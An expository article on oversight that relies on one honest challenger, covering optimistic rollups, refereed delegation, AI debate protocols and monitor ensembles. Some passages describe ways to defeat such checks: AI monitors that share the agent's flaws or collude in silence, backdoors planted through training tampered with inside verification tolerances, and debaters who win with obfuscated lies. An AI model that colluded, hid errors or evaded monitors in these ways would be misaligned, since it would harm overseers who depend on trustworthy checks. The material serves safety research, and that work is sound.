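# Oversight that relies on one honest challenger

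## What it means to rely on one honest challenger

Many oversight systems do no routine checking. One party puts forward a result or an action, which stands unless somebody objects, so everyone relies on at least one onlooker to spot and report any fault. Blockchain engineers call this a 1-of-N assumption, meaning that at least one of the N participants must be honest, whatever the others do. *Honest minority assumption*, a glossary entry from the blockchain project Celestia, gives the example of optimistic rollups, which run transactions away from a main blockchain and post only the results there. Their users are safe as long as at least one honest computer watches the results and submits proof of any fraud.

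The one-honest-challenger assumption involves four roles. The proposer is the party, human or AI, whose result or action stands unless someone objects. A checker is anyone who can examine the proposer's work, and a checker who objects becomes a challenger. The judge is the person, model or program that rules on the objection. The assumption is that whenever the proposer's work has a fault, at least one checker will notice it, object and get a hearing.

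### Four schemes that depend on it

Optimistic verification of computations is the most literal case. Computing on a blockchain is expensive because many machines repeat every step, so the operator of a rollup computes elsewhere and posts the answer with a deposit, which it loses if someone proves the answer wrong. Anyone who holds the data may object within a fixed time, called the challenge window, and a program on the main chain settles any dispute. If nobody objects before the window closes, the answer becomes final. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Teixeira describes a rollup where each claim covers twelve hours of transactions and carries a deposit of 0.5 ether, Ethereum's currency. With a seven-day window, at least fourteen claims are open to challenge at any moment, and whoever refutes a false one collects its deposit.

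Debate is a method for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems answer a question and then argue in short turns before a weaker judge, who picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater proposes its own answer and checks its rival's, and since one can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If a debater lets a false claim pass, the judge has little else to go on, and training may then reward the false claim.

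A monitor ensemble is a group of AI models that each check another model's work, such as the code changes of an autonomous programming agent. When the agent proposes a change, a flag from any one monitor triggers a review by a person or by a model the operator trusts more. If no monitor flags the change, it goes through. Developers may use copies of the agent itself as monitors, since few other models can follow what it does. Such a copy is an untrusted monitor because it may share the agent's flaws.

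Whistleblower channels apply the same pattern to organisations. Managers decide to release a product or sign a safety statement. An employee, a contractor or an AI model working inside the firm may report that something is wrong, and a regulator, court or board rules on the report. If nobody reports, the decision stands, and outsiders cannot tell whether nothing was wrong or people were afraid to speak up. Managers usually put up no deposit to back the decision. The challenge window may have no official end, though in practice it closes when the harm happens.

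### One honest participant or an honest majority

Schemes that count votes need far more honest participants than a one-of-N scheme, which needs only one. Byzantine consensus protocols let networked computers agree on a common record even when some of them misbehave. *Asymmetric distributed trust*, from the Cryptobern group at the University of Bern, gives the usual limit for these protocols as fewer than a third misbehaving. With nine participants, such a protocol tolerates two dishonest ones, a simple majority vote tolerates four, and a one-of-N scheme tolerates eight.

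The extra tolerance for dishonest members comes from the judge. Eight liars can outvote one honest member, but a judge who examines the content of objections can uphold a single correct one, however many others say that all is well. This works only if telling a correct objection from a false one takes much less effort than redoing the work. Otherwise, the problem shifts from missed faults to false alarms. Suppose each of nine monitors wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred, independently of the rest. Together they send 1 − 0.99⁹, or nearly 9 percent, of harmless actions to review, and someone has to check them all.

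### From competing provers to trust models

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) gave the idea an early mathematical form in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*. A verifier with modest computing power questions several oracles with unlimited computing power. At least one oracle is truthful, but the verifier does not know which. They compare the verifier to a busy judge facing two lawyers who have both mastered the case, one of whom wants the judge to get the facts right. They set aside situations where most oracles are truthful, because the verifier could then take a vote.

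Feige and colleagues' method settles a disagreement between oracles by having them compete. Suppose the question is which side has a winning strategy in a board game too large for the verifier to analyse. The verifier asks two oracles, and if they disagree, each plays the side it named. The truthful oracle has named the winning side and plays it perfectly, so it wins, and the verifier needs to know only the rules. With more oracles, the verifier has two that disagree play each other, discards the loser as a cheat and repeats. A truthful oracle never loses, however many cheats it meets. Feige and colleagues proved that such a verifier can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long that takes.

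Later work moved from oracles to practical settings. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, proposed that a customer give a computation to two competing cloud providers and trust the outcome, with high probability, if at least one of them is reliable. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) report in *Refereed Learning* that a protocol of this family is now in commercial use among competing, self-interested provers. They also extend the idea to choosing the better of two opaque machine-learning models. If one of the two provers is honest, the learner can come within a small factor of the better model's error after looking up the true answer for a single input, whereas comparable precision with one untrusted prover would require true answers for almost all possible inputs.

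Blockchain developers adopted the pattern for practical reasons. In a transcript published by Early Days of Ethereum, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes off-chain computation as trusted by default, with a period in which anyone can challenge it. In 2018 Irving and colleagues applied the contest to AI, replacing the perfect oracles with trained systems and the verifier with a person. They kept the PSPACE result as an analogy, but their proposal depends on one claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

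The vocabulary of "1 of N" owes much to an essay that Buterin later collected in *Proof of Stake*. He compares systems by asking how many people have to behave as expected, out of how many, what motivates them, and how badly the system fails if they don't. The answers to the first two questions range from "1 of 1", a single trusted operator, through "N/2 of N", an honest majority, to "1 of N" and finally "0 of N", where users check everything themselves. Buterin places 1 of N much closer to 0 of N than to the others, because users can switch to another participant if the one they rely on disappears or becomes dishonest.

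His own table, however, lists the safety of an optimistic rollup as depending on an honest majority of the underlying blockchain. The challenge has to reach that blockchain and the judge runs on it, so a dishonest majority there could defeat any number of honest challengers. Most one-of-N schemes depend on a similar layer, such as a court or a management chain, and a single honest challenger cannot ensure that this layer is trustworthy.

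### Why it looks like little to ask

Suppose a provider runs a large computation for a client and posts the result. A false result would earn the provider $1,000,000 if the client accepted it, but the provider would lose a $100,000 deposit if it were caught. Anyone can check the result for $10. If p is the probability that a false result gets through, cheating brings in an average of p × $1,000,000 and costs an average of (1 − p) × $100,000 in lost deposits. These amounts are equal when p = 1/11, or about 9 percent. If p is lower, a provider that cares only about money does better by being honest.

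Suppose nine mediocre checkers examine the result, and each independently misses a fault one time in three. The probability that all nine miss it is (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683. The provider's expected takings from a false result are then $51, against an almost certain loss of $100,000. The nine checks together cost $90. If the same checkers decided by majority vote, a false result would pass whenever five or more of them missed the fault. That happens about 14 percent of the time, which is well above the break-even point, so cheating would be profitable.

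Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, observe that the need for one honest challenger seems very easy to satisfy, then show how designs that rely on it can go wrong. Even apart from money, the figure of 1 in 20,000 assumes that the nine checkers miss faults independently. If one fault in a hundred is of a kind that none of the nine can see, the all-miss rate (the share of faults that every checker misses) is at least 1 percent, about 200 times higher, though each checker alone may look no worse than before. The calculation also assumes that all nine actually check, and that noticing a fault is enough to stop it.

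### The six conditions

Between a fault and its correction, six things have to go right.

1. Someone notices the fault. That takes access to the work and enough skill, as well as the effort of looking. Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters trained into honesty might forget how to point out lies, so that one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. A debater much stronger than its rival might also lie in ways the rival cannot refute.

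2. The checker who notices gains by objecting, or at least does not lose. Ten dollars is little, but a checker who expects no fraud has no reason to spend even that, a problem that the literature calls the verifier's dilemma. Buterin describes the search for fraud as slightly altruistic by default. An employee who reports an employer may need a good deal more altruism than that.

3. Nobody has bought or recruited the checker. The provider in the example could pay nine checkers $50,000 each to keep quiet and still clear $550,000. Lee and colleagues point to a cheaper trick, in which the proposer challenges itself under a second identity. The false result falls, but if the whole deposit goes to the first successful challenger, the provider gets its money back and can try again, while an honest checker who found the same fault earns nothing. AI monitors may not even need a bribe, if copies of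 one model share a disposition to stay silent.

4. The objection gets through in time. Teixeira assumes an attacker who can hold up chosen transactions for as long as a week in total, and against such an attacker a window of a few hours protects nobody. Resources count as well as time. Teixeira holds that the number of honest participants matters less than the resources they command, and so defines "one honest validator" as a unit of honest resources, such as capital and computing power, instead of a person. In one rollup design a lone validator with a hundredth of the necessary computing power can still keep false results out, but under sustained attack the rollup slows to a hundredth of its intended speed.

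5. The challenger wins before the judge. In a dispute over a computation a program can re-run the contested step. People are less dependable. Irving and colleagues cite belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion matches what one already believes, and a correct objection to a popular falsehood may run straight into it.

6. The ruling undoes the harm. Cancelling a false ledger entry works if nobody has yet withdrawn the money. No ruling can recall a leaked secret. If the provider's false result has already cost the client $1,000,000, the forfeited deposit covers a tenth of the loss, supposing the client receives any of it.

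The same checker has to meet the first four conditions, unless checkers share what they find. A scheme can fail even when some checkers are honest and skilled, if the checker who saw the fault took the bribe and the honest one never looked. Even a good lone checker can leave cheating profitable. Suppose each condition holds 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones held. All six then hold with probability 0.95⁶, about 74 percent. If the provider loses its deposit when all six hold and keeps the $1,000,000 otherwise, cheating earns it roughly $190,000 on average.

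Adding checkers improves the odds that somebody meets the first four conditions. It helps much less with the last two, because every challenger faces the same judge and depends on the same remedy. If the judge dismisses sound objections to 5 percent of faults, no matter who raises them, then at least 5 percent of faults survive however many checkers there are. That is about a thousand times the rate expected from the nine independent checkers.

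## Making an error in a computation provable by one challenger

Suppose a proposer reports the result of a program that took a billion steps to run, and a challenger says the result is wrong. The judge, perhaps a small program on a blockchain, can run only a few steps, and it cannot settle the dispute by majority vote because there is one party on each side. But if two runs of the same program end differently, there must be a first step where they differ. If the parties narrow the dispute to that step, the judge can settle it by running that step alone.

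Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed Delegation of Computation*, built a general protocol on this observation. A client with little computing power gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest. They wrote a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on live cloud servers.

### Halving the disputed stretch

A running program moves a computer from one state to the next, where a state is everything the machine holds at a given moment. Both parties start from the same program and input, so they agree on the first state, but they disagree about the last one.

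Each party summarises its states with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A party can therefore commit itself to one state by sending its hash, without having to send gigabytes of memory.

Suppose the proposer's run of a billion-step computation went wrong at step 700 million. The judge asks both parties for the hash of their state after step 500 million. The hashes match, so the first difference must be in the second half. The hashes after step 750 million differ, so the first difference must be between steps 500 and 750 million. At 625 million they match, which narrows the range to between 625 and 750 million. Each round halves the range, and since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, 30 rounds are enough to get from a billion steps to one. By then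 the judge has read 60 hashes, or about two kilobytes.

The judge must now run the remaining step, which reads and writes only a few bytes of memory. The parties prove what those bytes were with a Merkle tree. They hash each small block of memory, then hash the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, represents the whole memory. To prove that a block belongs to the tree, a party supplies the block and one neighbouring hash per level, and the judge recomputes the root. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for checking machine-learning results, uses a tree with 27 levels and 32-byte blocks to cover four gigabytes of memory. Proving any one block takes 27 hashes.

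A lying proposer's answers to the judge affect only where it gets caught. If it gives a false hash for the midpoint, the dispute moves to the first half, and otherwise it moves to the second. Either way, the remaining stretch starts from a state that the honest party has confirmed and ends in one that it rejects. When only one step is left, its starting state is therefore correct, and running it produces the honest party's result. An honest proposer can defeat a false challenge in the same way. With more than two parties, the judge settles disputes between two parties at a time, much as Feige and colleagues' verifier did with its oracles.

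### What the proof assumes

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum prove that this works for any efficiently computable function. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the program's length, so a program a thousand times longer needs ten more rounds. The proof assumes that no party can find two states with the same hash, because a party that could would be able to commit to one and later produce the other. They also give a one-round protocol for computations that split into many parallel parts, which works even against a cheat with unlimited computing power.

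The judge has little work to do, but the challenger must redo the whole computation to know that the result is wrong. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for neural networks, assumes that challengers have about as much computing power as the proposer. Who pays for the rerun is a separate problem, as is keeping a challenger from running out of time or money over a long series of disputes.

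At least one party must also be honest, as *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains. If all the servers give different wrong answers, the judge exposes all but one and accepts the last one's answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the judge to examine.

The parties need the same program and the same inputs. A challenger who lacks the inputs cannot rerun the computation, so a proposer could protect a false result by withholding them. The inputs therefore have to be public, or at least open to every possible challenger. The computation must also be deterministic, meaning that the same program and input always give exactly the same result. Much ordinary software is deterministic or can be made so with little effort, but neural networks as people usually run them are not.

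Cryptographic proofs of computation would remove the need for an honest challenger, because the proposer attaches a short proof that anyone can check. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving a single pass of a network with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, took over a minute. Refereed delegation instead requires at least one extra run of the program and, occasionally, a dispute.

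### Making neural networks reproducible

Conway and colleagues applied the halving procedure to inference, the running of a trained model. On a blockchain, even multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers would use over 3 billion gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, far more than fits in a block. Their system, opML, therefore works like an optimistic rollup. The halving procedure narrows a dispute to one machine instruction, which a program on the blockchain carries out.

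To keep normal use fast, Conway and colleagues compile the same source code twice. One version runs on whatever hardware the proposer has. The other, used for disputes, is slower but gives the same result on any machine. The dispute version has only four gigabytes of memory, while a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 26. Disputes therefore proceed in several phases, which do much of the work at close to normal speed and load data only when needed. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary PC without a graphics processor (GPU). They contrast this with a cryptographic proof for a model of 1 million parameters, which took around 80 minutes.

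All this depends on the two versions agreeing to the last digit, which is hard to arrange. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

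GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and different GPUs split them differently, so two honest parties can get slightly different numbers. Hashes show only whether two states are identical, so the protocol treats a slight mismatch as a sign of incorrect computation, as *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) points out. The halving would then lead the judge to the first harmless rounding difference, perhaps millions of steps before any real fraud.

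One remedy is to make every machine produce the same digits. Conway and colleagues use fixed-point arithmetic, which makes the model slightly less accurate, and software that handles fractions identically on every machine. Arun and colleagues keep the usual arithmetic but fix the order of operations. In their library, RepOps, a GPU may compute different entries of a matrix at the same time, but it must add the terms of each entry in a set order.

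The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. On a 40-gigabyte A100 GPU, inference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58 percent longer and training took 67 percent longer. On the smaller T4, the same tasks took 218 and 374 percent longer. An 8-billion-parameter model on a larger A100 took roughly twice as long as usual.

Exact results also let Arun and colleagues settle disputes about training. Training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, and hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step. The trainers therefore save perhaps 20 checkpoints during the run. In a dispute, the judge finds the first checkpoint that differs, and both trainers rerun the steps between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training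 step. By then they have redone less than 6 percent of the training.

Within that step, the judge looks for the first operator, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the two trainers differ. If they disagree about the operator's inputs or the structure of the network, the judge can rule from the committed records. The judge has to run the operator itself only if they agree on the inputs but differ on the output, and running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. RepOps, as published, covers programs that run on one GPU. Large training runs combine results from many GPUs, and would also need a fixed order for combining them.

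### Accepting results that are close enough

The alternative is to let results differ by a small amount. Yao and colleagues set a tolerance for each operator in two ways. They calculate a worst-case limit from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions. They also run the model on different GPUs and base a second tolerance on how much the results differ. For language models, the measured tolerance is 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated one.

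A challenger reruns the model and objects if its result differs from the proposer's by more than the measured tolerance. The dispute then narrows to one operator, as before. The worst-case limit is looser, but a program can apply it on its own, so one honest challenger is enough. The tighter limit requires a committee to evaluate the operator and vote, and most of its members must be honest.

The measured limit is modestly more secure than the worst-case limit. When Yao and colleagues attacked the scheme with small, carefully chosen errors, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B got past the worst-case limit. None got past the measured limit, even after they tripled it, and no honest result failed. Normal operation became only 0.3 percent slower. They also found that small errors, each within its limit, do not naturally compound into a wrong answer.

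Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, reduce the computation needed for checking. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A checker already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in one parallel pass. They estimate that checking takes about 1 percent as much computation as inference. In their timings for a model with 7 billion parameters, the checking pass took 33 milliseconds and inference took 1,278, which is closer to 3 percent.

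VeriLLM's tolerance is meant to catch a provider that saves money by running a quantized model, a version compressed to lower precision. The paper compares internal values from an Apple M4 and an RTX 5090 graphics card. When both ran the same model, at most 4.7 percent of the sampled values differed in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. When the graphics card ran a quantized version, 16 to 19 percent did. The 4.7 percent figure came from the smallest sample, which had 64 values, and is close to the stricter of VeriLLM's two limits, 5 percent. The results come from one model and one pair of devices. Like the tighter check in TAO, VeriLLM relies on an honest majority, in this case of all the verifiers in the network.

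*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a protocol that checks far less of the computation. The provider commits to all the internal values of the network for one query. The client picks an output unit at random and recomputes its value from the units that feed into it. The client then picks one of those units and does the same, continuing back to the input. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, and the client can do the checking without a challenger.

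The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It covers a provider that substitutes a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. In experiments on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, such substitutes never passed. Several attempts to forge internal values for a chosen wrong answer also failed, but a cleverer forgery might still work.

### What a cheat can hide inside a tolerance

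A model usually gives whichever answer has the highest score. If "approve" scores 12.001 and "reject" scores 12.000, an error of 0.002 is enough to change the decision. A cheat who knows the tolerance would therefore look for nearly tied scores and alter them just enough to change the answer.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested this kind of attack on training. In their scheme, a provider trains a model for a client, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states. After the provider has committed, a random draw selects some intervals for a committee to rerun. The committee compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training will adjust each parameter. To set the tolerance, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded the largest differences, which they tripled for the attack tests.

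Honest training rarely failed the check. In the main tests, it exceeded even the untripled limits less than 0.5 percent of the time. The worst rate was 1.1 percent, when the tripled limits from a mathematics dataset were reused on a different dataset.

Su and colleagues found that crude cheating was easy to catch. When they had the provider skip a tenth of the data in a training step, for example, or use less precise arithmetic than promised, the resulting differences were typically between 700 and 2 million times the limit.

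The subtler attack nudged each training update towards a chosen wrong answer, by as much as the tolerance allowed. Su and colleagues aimed it at the 100 examples where the model's correct answer had the narrowest lead. Without any check, 86 of the 100 attacks on the language model Qwen3-4B succeeded. When the attacks had to stay within the tolerance, none did, and the average gain in the wrong answer's score fell from 0.618 to about 0.000003. The choice of measurement matters a great deal. An older method, Proof-of-Learning, compares the parameters and sums up the difference in one number. With intervals of 2,000 steps, it let all the attacks on the same model through.

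The success rate of zero applies only to intervals that the committee reruns. OVIG's reported overhead of 14.3 percent assumes a run of a million steps, divided into 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. A provider that tampers with one interval therefore escapes detection 95 percent of the time, and one that tampers with ten escapes about 60 percent of the time. In a separate experiment without the check, altering 100 training steps was enough to plant a chosen wrong answer, and each interval contains 2,000 steps. Su and colleagues rely on the provider's deposit to deter such tampering, but it may not deter a provider that values the backdoor more than the money.

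Testing the finished model would not have revealed the tampering either. In that experiment, an image classifier with planted errors scored 93.06 percent on a standard benchmark, compared with 93.14 percent for an honestly trained one.

### A correct run of a bad program

All these methods compare a result with what a stated program should have produced. A provider therefore passes every check if it faithfully runs a model with a hidden backdoor or trains on data that somebody had already poisoned. Anchuri and colleagues say that they start from a correctly trained model.

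Grading the output instead of checking the computation can miss a substituted model. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) discusses networks where small assessor models grade each answer. A provider in such a network can charge for a model with 70 billion parameters and secretly run one with 8 billion, as long as the answers still get good grades. A client who cares about both the quality of an answer and the model that produced it has to check them separately.

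Refereed learning, Canetti and colleagues' method for choosing the better of two models, does address quality. In its simplest version, the learner draws a sample of cases and asks two provers for each model's prediction and the true answer in each case. If the provers disagree about any value, the learner checks one disputed value and from then on trusts the prover that had it right. Canetti and colleagues give the example of models predicting how proteins interact, where finding the true answer means making the proteins and imaging them. The honest prover must already know the true answers for the sample.

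This works less well when both models are very good, because they may differ only on rare cases that can take the provers exponentially long to find. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol avoids this delay if the provers can query the models but not look inside them.

Refereed learning also needs a true answer that somebody can look up. An experiment can show whether two proteins bind, but no such test shows whether a plan is wise or advice is safe. The judge also can't narrow such a dispute by repeated halving to a single step that can be checked mechanically, so it has to weigh the two sides' arguments.

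## Choosing debate rules under which an honest debater can win

When a judge weighs arguments, the more persuasive debater may win whether or not their claim is true. Debate theorists therefore look for rules that let an honest debater win without working much harder than a liar or needing many human judgements. In most of their papers, Alice proposes and defends an answer, and Bob is the only challenger. Either may lie, so good rules let an honest Alice successfully defend a right answer whatever Bob argues, and let an honest Bob refute a wrong answer whatever Alice argues.

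### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues began with debaters that can compute anything and a judge that can compute very little. With one statement from Alice, the judge can settle questions whose answers can be proved with a short piece of evidence. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if her statement survives every possible reply, and the judge can settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

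One example applies the halving procedure for disputed computations to counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499 to match her claim, but the true figures, 41,538 and 36,960, add up to 78,498, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half with a false figure, and the judge divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add. No existing computer could count all the primes of up to 100 digits, but the same procedure would take only 333 rounds for them.

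The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits of the transcript it must read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, that comes to 23 bits, 20 of them for the gate's number.

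They prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, they put the number at around 20, which is close to the minimum if the answer depends on every bit. If answering that question took a circuit of a trillion gates, this method would use 43 bits.

In both examples, Bob must know where Alice's error is. The challenger in an optimistic rollup knows because it has rerun the computation. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do the same, but real AI systems can't.

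### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates obfuscation with a large number x, the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice says that x is prime. Bob knows that this is false, because a quick test (Miller–Rabin) can show that a number has factors without revealing them. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these subclaims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which. The widely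 used RSA encryption system relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

Bob can only guess which subclaim is false. If Alice hides one false subclaim among ten in each of six rounds, he will guess right in all six rounds once in a million debates, and Alice will win the rest.

Questioning Alice about the factor won't help, because she doesn't know it either. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any true argument. In cases like this, lying is much easier than refuting the lie, whereas Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the reverse. The human debaters in the tests found the trick without anyone planning it, so AI debaters trained to win may well find it too.

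### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check, so Bob doesn't have to guess. Bob goes through the steps and names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, a single human judgement settles the debate, however long the argument is. The method covers any question whose answer a person could verify, given enough patience, by reading a full written argument.

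The simplest version assumes that people always answer the same question in the same way. If answers vary, a dishonest Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but would almost never occur together, like someone who reports thirty coin tosses one at a time and says heads every time. Irving and colleagues had already noticed this loophole.

In the 2023 protocol, Alice states only the probability of each outcome, and the two debaters draw the outcome together. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as one of them picked honestly, and it decides the outcome according to Alice's stated probabilities.

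Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says three people in four would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob disputes this, so the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

The number of human ratings the judge needs depends on how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in opinion. Suppose that when people's answers to every question shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by at most K points. The number of ratings then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K equal to 1, the published constants require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's stated probability. Those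 constants look larger than necessary, and a tuned version should need far fewer ratings. But K can be as large as the number of steps, and then the method saves nothing.

Human judges take part only during training. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors propose trusting Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. The assumption that there is one honest challenger then depends on Bob alone.

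Writing everything down may also be impossible. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when another AI could follow a short version. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Spelling out only the parts that Bob disputes would take much less work, but then Bob has to choose which parts to dispute, and Alice can obfuscate again.

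### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, lets Alice argue in parts without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges what is left.

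Alice collects a reward from Bob, proportional to the size of his error, if she is right about whether his estimate is too high or too low. Nobody knows the truth before the last round, so the judge measures Bob's consistency by comparing his earlier estimate for a claim with the one implied by his new estimates for its parts.

In the ten-range example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. This gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will most likely pick a true subclaim, where Bob's figure is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again, the error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

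A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose x really is prime and all ten subclaims are true. Bob can still give each subclaim 90 percent and the whole claim zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice can't point to a subclaim with a large error.

The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10, since a 10 percent chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

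If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even if she is right, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for arguments that combine many imprecise human judgements. It is a poor fit for mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a proof. They suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

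The proof shows that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can limit her winnings using comparable computing power. "Comparable" is used loosely here, because the bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts at a time.

The proof also gives developers no practical way to build Bob, because it constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob as good as the one in the proof. Anyone who uses the protocol should work from the July 2026 revision, because the main theorem in an earlier version had an error in the definition of stability.

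### Checking at random and rejecting fragile arguments

Three researchers found and corrected that error, and then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but this time she says which are true and which are false. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

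Suppose Alice's claim holds if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. A paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17/66 chance, or about a quarter, of being one of those. Ten different picks have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

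Now suppose she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If even one of those 50 doesn't, she loses her majority. Bob would have to check 45 of them for a 90 percent chance of finding it, and all 50 to be certain. Under these rules, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

Bob measures the sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. The weights of any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1, and Bob looks for the weights with the smallest total. Computer scientists call this total the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. When Alice claims 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9, but when she claims only 50, each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. The rules set a limit on ρ in advance. If Alice stays within it, Bob draws a subclaim with probability proportional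 to its weight, and if her conclusion is false, his chance of drawing a false answer is at least 1/ρ.

That answer may also be too hard for a person to judge, so the debate continues for d rounds. In each round Bob keeps following the lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so he catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie, and about 3,000 debates would expose a lie with a probability of 95 percent. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, whereas exploring every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each of five levels would mean examining about 9.5 billion subclaims.

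Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it uses human judgement only by asking questions. In the example, Bob and the judge together would need at least about 920 answers to be right at least 95 percent of the time. This limit applies even if they see the whole breakdown of the argument in advance, as long as every question at the bottom is different. It also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one answer but Bob has to predict how a person would judge each of the billions of steps.

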